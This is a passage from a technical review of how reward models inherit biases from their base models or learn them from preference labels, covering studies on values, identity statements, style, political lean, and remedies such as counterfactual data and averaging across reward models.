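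The bias may also have persisted because Christian and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices with a shared dimension, or rank, of 32. For a matrix of 3,000 by 3,000 weights, LoRA trains 192,000 numbers instead of nine million. This saves memory but restricts how much training can change the hidden states, so full fine-tuning on the same pairs might have removed more of the bias.

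A more basic problem is that the preference comparisons may have little to do with these values. If so, a bias that remains after training on them has not been shown to resist preference training.

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) searched UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for material on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. They had GPT-4o judge whether each response supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

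*Feedback Forensics* (2025) suggests the same about votes from chatbot arenas. Ethical considerations were relevant to about 19% of the arena pairs, compared with 71% for structured formatting. In PRISM, a data set focused on value-laden subjects, ethical considerations were relevant to 48% of pairs and structured formatting to 20%. Developers who want comparison data to correct a base model's values therefore need to choose prompts where values make a difference.

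Bhatia and colleagues then tested what happens when the pairs do differ in values. They had a large Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama assistant on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the assistant's implicit reward. When the supporting responses were preferred, the probability of a supportive answer about immigration rose by 0.53. When the opposing responses were preferred, the assistant shifted only partly towards opposition, which did not become its main stance.

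Reinforcement learning with PPO on the same data changed the probability of support by 0.00 in the first case and −0.02 in the second. This is weak evidence about reward models, because the penalty for departing from the starting model can keep an assistant's stance from changing even if the reward model has fully learned the new one. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to this penalty, and weakening it allowed larger shifts. The DPO result is more informative. It indicates that the Bradley-Terry loss can change values quickly when the labels favor the change, and that it is more effective when the labels agree with the starting model's leanings than when they oppose them.

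The experiment by Christian and colleagues did not include value-laden pairs like these. It shows how training on general preference data, which is how most developers train reward models, affects a bias as a side effect. It is not evidence that a base model's values persist when the training labels contradict them. The experiment also measured only agency and communion, and training on 100,000 pairs might remove the difference in those two while leaving others that nobody measured.

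### Other studies that vary the base model

Differences in ability between base models remain after reward training on well over 100,000 preference pairs. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models on two preference collections, of 270,000 and 80,000 pairs, varying the base model while keeping the data the same. After training on both collections, the best reward model built on an instruction-tuned Llama scored 89.6 for safety on RewardBench 2, and the best one built on an instruction-tuned Qwen scored 79.8. Safety is the part of the benchmark most closely related to values, but a lower score may just as easily reflect a weaker ability to interpret requests as a different standard for what to refuse.

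These reward models also still slightly favoured text from their own base-model family after training. This bias appeared within each group of models trained on the same collection, so differences in preference data cannot explain it. The data did have a separate effect, as reward models trained on the larger collection, which includes responses from the Allen Institute for AI's assistant Tulu, favoured Tulu's responses more.

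Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a cleaner design, though they studied instruction tuning, not preference training. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as allocating money differently because the question mentions an irrelevant percentage. If the instruction data determined the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases, whichever pretrained model they started from.

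The models' biases grouped more by base model than by instruction data. Grouping by base model had a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data. This score compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group, and its maximum is 1. Both values are low, so even models with the same base differed a great deal. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which may account for some of the separation. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fully fine-tuned, so LoRA is not the only reason that biases group by base model.

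Itzhak and colleagues also found that individual biases varied somewhat between seeds, slightly more than scores on a knowledge test did. Some were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. The agency and communion rankings may vary just as much, which is a good reason to repeat the runs on Skywork and Unified Feedback before relying on a threshold.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, followed values through preference training itself. They gave assistants short scenes in which a speaker has to comment on someone's cake, poem or presentation after privately rating it from one to five stars. The assistant chose among eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not terrible". The researchers fitted its choices with a model from psychology in which the value of a remark u is

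U(u) = ω₁ · information + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · appearance

Information is how well the listener could work out the true rating from the remark, kindness is how good the remark would make the listener feel, and appearance is how well the remark conveys that the speaker has a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ describe how the assistant trades these off. An assistant with a large ω₁ tells the baker of a one-star cake that it was terrible, while one with a large ω₂ says something nicer.

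Murthy and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's comparisons, using either DPO or PPO. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback increased the weight on information, and Anthropic's comparisons increased the weight on kindness, but Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama in every combination of dataset and training method. The Skywork run showed a very similar pattern of early change followed by a lasting gap.

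The resemblance is limited evidence about reward models, because these are assistants. All the assistants also went through supervised training on the preferred responses first, which may have reduced the differences between the base models before they were measured. And every PPO run used the same existing reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and was trained on parts of both data sets. Under PPO, though, the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project did converge, settling at about 0.7 for both base models and both data sets, on a scale where 1 is pure honesty. Under DPO, which has no separate reward model, Qwen went almost to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced. The shared reward model may explain the convergence under PPO, but Murthy and colleagues did not test this.

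Studies that follow a model through its training stages differ on how much the preference stage changes. Bhatia and colleagues find that instruction tuning largely sets an assistant's stances and that standard preference data barely alter them, though some of their figures support this less clearly. In the three-billion-parameter Llama, instruction tuning on Alpaca raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.15, and training with UltraFeedback and SimPO, a variant of DPO, then raised it by 0.18.

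A stage-by-stage analysis of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with public training data, also found large changes in the preference stage. The analysis ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers expressed them. The ranking changed most during the final round of instruction tuning and during DPO, and least during the subsequent reinforcement learning, which used only automatically checkable rewards. Instruction tuning moved the model towards values associated with safety, and DPO moved it part of the way back. Much of the movement tracked how readily the model refuses requests, so the results for the 265 values were not independent. The analysis covered only one base model, so it cannot show whether models from different families would have ended up with the same values.

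These groups disagree partly because they measured different things. A stance on immigration can change when an assistant learns to give neutral answers, as it did when Bhatia and colleagues tuned models on conversations with GPT-3.5. Instruction data don't usually target a preference for one word over another or a susceptibility to misleading numbers. The base model's influence seems to last longest in behaviors that later training data rarely address.

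### Whether preference pretraining would help

Preference pretraining uses far more comparisons than any of these experiments. WorldPM used 15 million pairs, about 140 times as many as the largest Unified Feedback subset. If only the number of pairs mattered, preference pretraining should easily remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, and perhaps Qwen's bias as well.

The comparison exaggerates how much the stage would change a model. Each WorldPM update used so many pairs that training made only 1,536 updates, while the run on 106,000 pairs made about 13,000. Forum votes on programming answers also provide little information about agency and communion, even in large numbers.

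The choice of training loss could matter as much as the amount of data. Anthropic's version of preference pretraining includes a language-modelling loss, which, like the regulariser that Yang and colleagues used, rewards hidden states that still predict text well. It might therefore preserve a base model's values along with its abilities. WorldPM used only the Bradley-Terry loss, so it might remove more of the bias, but it would also have less protection against losing useful knowledge.

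The stage could also add values of its own. Because every base model would learn from the same votes, their scores might converge on what forum users like. The gap between models would then shrink as if a bias had been removed, even though another had replaced it. In *Feedback Forensics*, arena voters showed no preference for polite responses, unlike the people behind the other data sets, and did not clearly favour less harmful ones. Arena visitors are not Stack Exchange users, but the result shows that a large public source of votes can have leanings that paid labelers don't share. More hopefully, WorldPM relied less on length as training went on, which shows that more votes can weaken a crude tendency. But many votes contradicted that tendency, and more votes would not weaken a leaning that they never contradict.

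The main studies of preference pretraining could not have detected either effect. Anthropic's 2021 study used only the company's own language models, and WorldPM used only Qwen2.5, so neither study could show whether models from different families grew more alike. How preference pretraining affects inherited bias remains an open question.

A direct test would be practical with small models. Researchers could start from the pretrained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen and prepare each in four ways: with no preliminary stage, with several million forum pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss alone, with the same pairs and an added language-modelling loss, and with the same pairs after shuffling the labels at random. The shuffled version would help separate the effect of the votes from the effect of further training on forum text. The researchers would then fine-tune all the models identically on about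 50,000 comparisons, few enough that Llama and Gemma should still differ without the preliminary stage. Three seeds for each combination would make 36 reward models.

The researchers would need to measure the models' final positions as well as the gap between them. If the votes remove inherited bias, the gap between families should shrink more with real labels than with shuffled ones. If the voters' values replace it, the average position of the three families should also move, and end up somewhere different when the experiment is repeated with Reddit votes. If the gap closes only without the language-modelling loss, developers would have to choose between keeping a base model's knowledge and discarding its values. The test should use pairs of full answers as well as single words.

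## Biases learned from labels, their effect on assistants, and remedies

Reward models also learn biases from their comparison data. These need different remedies from inherited biases, because training on more comparisons of the same kind can weaken a bias that came from the base model but will reinforce one that came from the comparisons.

### Telling the two sources apart

Researchers can find the source of a bias by training several reward models and varying either the base model or the data. If different base models are trained on identical comparisons, a difference in the resulting scores comes from the base models, and if the same base model is trained on different comparisons, it comes from the data. Training two base models on each of two data sets is enough for both tests. A bias can also come from both sources, because the base model's hidden states influence how much training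 on one comparison changes the scores of other responses.

Christian and colleagues ran the first test by training Llama and Gemma on the same pairs, and found that the two models ranked agency and communion words differently. Many studies of bias run neither test. They examine finished reward models that differ in base model, data, size and training method at once, so they can show that a bias exists but not where it came from.

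### Statements of identity

The clearest evidence of a bias from comparison data comes from Kumar, He and colleagues (2025). In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, they varied both the comparison data and the base model. They put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of responses and checked how the reward models' choices changed. The comparison data came from votes on Reddit advice forums and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

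In the main example, a Llama 2 reward model with seven billion parameters learned from votes on legal advice. It preferred a response beginning "I am a woman." to the same response without that sentence 98.8% of the time, and to the same response beginning "I am a man." 90% of the time. These figures make the bias seem larger than it is, because even the smallest difference in score decides the choice when the responses are otherwise identical.

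A harder test adds the statement to the response that voters liked less, so that it has to outweigh a real difference in quality. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse response lowered accuracy from 79% to 61%. On a human resources forum, accuracy fell to 47%, worse than guessing, when the better response began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman."

Kumar and colleagues then trained seven base models on the legal-advice votes, and all seven became sensitive to such statements. Before this training, each base model showed different preferences when asked directly which response was better. For example, Flan-T5 strongly favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon did the reverse. After training on Reddit votes, the models converged on favouring "I am a woman." and "I am black." After training on Anthropic's comparisons instead, unaltered responses did at least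 as well as any others, and "I am white." beat "I am black." The bias therefore depended more on the training data than on the base model.

This result does not mean that Reddit's voters favour women or Black people. Language models wrote the responses in Anthropic's data, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that human-like statements look unnatural there. On an advice forum, a personal statement might resemble first-hand experience. That would explain why the unaltered response came last after training on Reddit votes, but the researchers did not test it. They also did not train on shuffled labels, which would show whether the votes or the forum text alone caused the change. The result still matters for preference pretraining because Reddit votes were one of Anthropic's three public sources.

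### Length, formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models' stylistic preferences with the labels the models had learned from. For each of five features, GPT-4o rewrote a response to each of 100 questions to contain more of the feature, then rewrote the result to contain less. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting wouldn't appear in only one version. Three people and four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, judged each pair.

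People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models in 47.5%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. The reward models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. People chose the flattering response about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Commercial language models used as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases.

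The labels partly explain these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference set, which all four reward models trained on. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The study's main correlations between the features and choices, −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, come from the rewritten test pairs, not from these training labels. They show that the models relied on the features more than people did, but they don't explain the difference.

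The labels leaned most strongly towards structure, the feature on which reward models and people agreed most. On jargon, where models and people disagreed widely, the labels leaned only 54 to 46. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models magnify small regularities in their data. This is plausible because a feature that is easy to detect can lower the loss a little on many pairs. But two of the four models were regularised models from Yang and colleagues, which had first been trained on other public data that the analysis did not cover. Bharadwaj and colleagues also did not vary the data while holding the base model fixed, so they have not shown that the labels are the source of the biases.

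### Labels that a reward model does not learn

Some labels have no effect on a reward model's choices, or the opposite of the intended effect. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAssistant reward models built on the same small language model, DeBERTa. The second was also trained on 160,800 response pairs from Anthropic's comparison data. The table shows how the two models ranked those pairs, and how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label.

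| First model | Second model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| matched the label | matched the label | 48% | 86% |
| contradicted it | matched it | 26% | 74% |
| contradicted it | contradicted it | 18% | 34% |
| matched it | contradicted it | 8% | 47% |

The added comparisons raised agreement with the labels from 57% to 74%. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance", but many of those labels may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo rejected or was indifferent to most of the labels that both reward models contradicted. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers more than a third of the time, so a reward model that always agreed with the researchers would contradict the crowdworkers' labels just as often.

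The added comparisons also changed which features earned high scores. With other features held constant, harmless text went from scoring 0.85 points below harmful text to scoring 2.09 points above it, while the advantage of eloquent text fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both models share a base model, so these changes must come from the added training. Revel and colleagues find that noisy labels partly explain why the second model still contradicted a quarter of the labels. Because they studied only one base model, they cannot tell whether something inherited from it also contributes.

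### Political lean and favoured opinions

Reward models can develop a political lean when trained on data that contain almost no politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair. Three released reward models all gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia on each of four data sets of true and false statements, ranging from everyday facts to science questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and data set, the reward model also leaned left, and larger models usually leaned further.

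Political content in the training data does not explain the lean. It made up about 2% of one data set and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found. They also trained a very simple model on short word sequences to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones merely shared a style. That model reproduced the lean on only one data set, the one containing everyday facts written by language models. The direction of the lean also varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on climate and labor unions and right-leaning ones scoring higher on taxes and the death penalty.

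Four different data sets gave similar results, and the base models were all from the Pythia family, so Pythia is a plausible source of the political lean. Its pretraining may have associated some right-leaning claims with falsehoods, and training on truthfulness could then lower the scores of both. But Fulay and colleagues did not train another family on the same data or measure the lean of the pretrained Pythia models, and they leave the source open. The test statements could also be slanted, for example if GPT-3.5 wrote the left-leaning ones more persuasively.

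In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found a different pattern using opinion surveys. Elle compared seven released reward models with 60 demographic groups on 493 survey questions, converting each model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities and measuring how close these were to the share of a group that gave each answer. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They ranked the groups by closeness in fairly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

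This seems hard to reconcile with a left-leaning bias, especially since both studies tested UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. The way Elle measured closeness may be part of the reason. A reward model that scores all answers similarly gives them nearly equal probabilities, so it will look close to any group whose members disagree and far from any group with uniform views. Groups with more extreme political ideologies did rank low, as this explanation predicts. Including a model that gives every answer the same score in the comparison would show how much of the ranking this effect accounts for.

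Elle also tested the models for stereotypes and found no shared pattern. In one test, UltraRM chose stereotyped sentences over their opposites for every demographic group, while most of the other models showed little preference. But all the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups. Since the seven models differ in both data and base model, the study does not identify the source of any of these biases.

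### Two routes into the assistant

A bias can reach an assistant through the reward or through the penalty that keeps the assistant near its starting model. A short calculation separates the two. For an assistant trained all the way to the optimum, applying the implicit-reward formula to two answers A and B gives

log[ π(A) / π(B) ] = log[ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] + [ r(A) − r(B) ] / β

where π is the trained assistant and π₀ is its starting model. The first term on the right carries over the starting model's leaning. The second adds the reward model's, divided by the penalty strength β.

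Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job abroad. Answer A recommends going, answer B recommends staying near family, and both are equally well argued. The reward model scores A higher by 0.2, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that it expects 55% of people to prefer A. The table shows how often the trained assistant would give answer A:

| Chance of A under the starting model | Equal scores | A scores 0.2 higher, β = 0.1 | A scores 0.2 higher, β = 0.05 |
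|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |

An almost even split of opinion can turn into a nearly uniform answer, even if the reward model correctly reflects that 55% of people prefer A. A leaning can also come from the starting model, and the column for equal scores shows that training leaves it unchanged when the reward model scores both answers equally. Actual training usually stops short of the optimum, so these percentages show the direction of the effect better than its size.

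Other methods can magnify even smaller gaps. GRPO standardises scores within each group, so in a group that is half A and half B, A receives +1 and B receives −1 whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.002. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so with four samples from an evenly divided starting model, it returns A about 94% of the time, however small the gap. Elle's claim that reward models with the same preference rankings will produce the same trained language models is true for best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning with a penalty the size of the gap also matters.

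### Evidence from assistants

Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, show how much the starting model can matter. They studied assistants trained with DPO, which also penalises departures from a reference model. The language models continued sentences in which a named person discloses a gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid", and a classifier judged whether the continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table gives the share of negative portrayals for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people minus the share for men and women, in percentage points:

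| Model | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | DPO from the pretrained model | DPO from the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Every DPO run used the same three collections of comparisons and the same β of 0.1, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the starting model. In all four cases, the instruction-tuned start led to a larger disparity. The comparisons had mixed effects when training began from the pretrained model. The disparity more than doubled in the larger Llama model. Ovalle and colleagues count the other three cases as significant reductions, but the fall for the smaller Llama model is 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

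In DPO, the starting model supplies both the initial weights and the reference for the penalty, so these results do not isolate the penalty's effect. Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xiao and others as evidence that bias can pass through the penalty. Ovalle and colleagues report that the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models can preserve biased signals from their base models, so the two routes can reinforce each other.

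However, the classifier's score doesn't distinguish contempt for a person from sympathy with someone facing discrimination. In one example it counted as negative, a person "is living a lie" and fears that her bosses will fire her if they find out. A passage like that may express either attitude.

None of these studies includes a comparable experiment on whether reward models pass their inherited values on to assistants. The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues measured performance, not values. A direct test would be to train copies of one assistant against a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that had learned from identical comparisons, and then check whether the assistants gave different advice.

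Such a test should also vary the assistant's model family. Developers have a reason to use the same family for the assistant and the reward model, because a mismatch can hurt performance. But if both start from Llama, both terms in the formula may favour agency, so matching them could improve performance while adding the reward model's inherited bias to the assistant's.

### Changing the comparisons

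Collecting more comparisons of the same kind helps only against inherited biases, and even where the labels are sound, the return on additional data is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much optimisation can improve an assistant's true reward:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is how far the assistant may move from its starting model (measured as a KL divergence), σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the chance that a response is a suitable answer to a prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the other quantity, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, but it can still magnify errors in the scores. If data are the constraint, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons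 raises the limit by about 11% when p is 1 and about 20% when p is 0.01.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of the true preferences, so any bias in that model counts as correct in their experiments. The result is a reason not to optimise harder than the data can support. A larger β is an easy way to limit optimisation, but it also keeps the assistant closer to the starting model and its biases.

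Developers can instead add comparisons designed to make an irrelevant feature uninformative. Kumar and colleagues copied each pair three times, put randomly chosen identity statements in front of the responses, and left the labels unchanged. Since each statement was as likely to precede the better response as the worse one, the model could not use it to predict the label. After this training, the statements affected Llama 2's accuracy far less, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed. Training with statements about race also reduced sensitivity to statements about gender, though less than training with gender statements did. The method requires up to four times as much training data.

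Bharadwaj and colleagues used a more pointed version of this idea. They selected Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs. This takes only 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
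|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. Scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed. When the researchers treated length, jargon and vagueness together, scores there fell by about 0.9% on average.

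Because the method always puts the added feature in the losing response, the model learns to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it, a weakness that random placement avoids. The penalty helps when a reward model scores jargon much higher than people do, but it can do harm when the model's scores already match people's preferences, as they did for structure. Developers should therefore measure people's preferences before applying the correction. With flattery, however, a developer may want an assistant that flatters less than people would reward, so more disagreement with the labelers could be a success.

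Adding a description of the intended audience to the prompt is much cheaper, but Elle found no evidence that it works reliably. Elle tested three ways of telling a reward model which demographic group to represent, including a short biography and a direct instruction to answer as a member of the group. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the added text.

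### Changing the base model or its pretraining

A developer worried about inherited values can choose a different base model. Doing so before training adds no expense, but the model with the preferred values may be worse at judging responses. The developer also has to decide which values to compare, and a model that looks balanced on agency and communion may be skewed on others.

A developer could also average the scores of reward models built on different base models. If one model overrates A by 0.2 and another underrates it by the same amount, the average is unbiased. But averaging does not remove biases the models share, including those learned from the same labels, and it requires running every response through each model. The developer must also put the scores on a common scale, or the model with the widest spread will have the most influence on the average. Aouad and colleagues cite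 earlier evidence that combining reward models can reduce overoptimisation, but that evidence does not measure the effect on inherited values.

The most thorough remedy is to change what the base model learns in pretraining. Developers can filter out unwanted text, or condition the model by marking text as good or bad so that it learns to tell the two apart. Christian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Korbak and others, which found that pretraining language models in line with human preferences worked better than aligning them afterwards. They also cite three studies from 2025. Maini and others found that safeguards built into pretraining protected models from malicious attacks better than later training did. O'Brien and others, and a team at Anthropic led by Chen, found that filtering pretraining data reduced the risks from such attacks.

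As Christian and colleagues describe them, the 2025 studies concern safety and resistance to attack. They do not establish that filtering would change how a reward model ranks "freedom" and "love". A filter for dangerous material has a fairly clear target, but nobody has identified the texts that made Llama and Gemma differ on agency and communion. Most developers also would not want to remove ordinary writing about ambition or family. Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, so it is available mainly to the companies that make base models. Most developers of reward models start from weights that someone else has trained.
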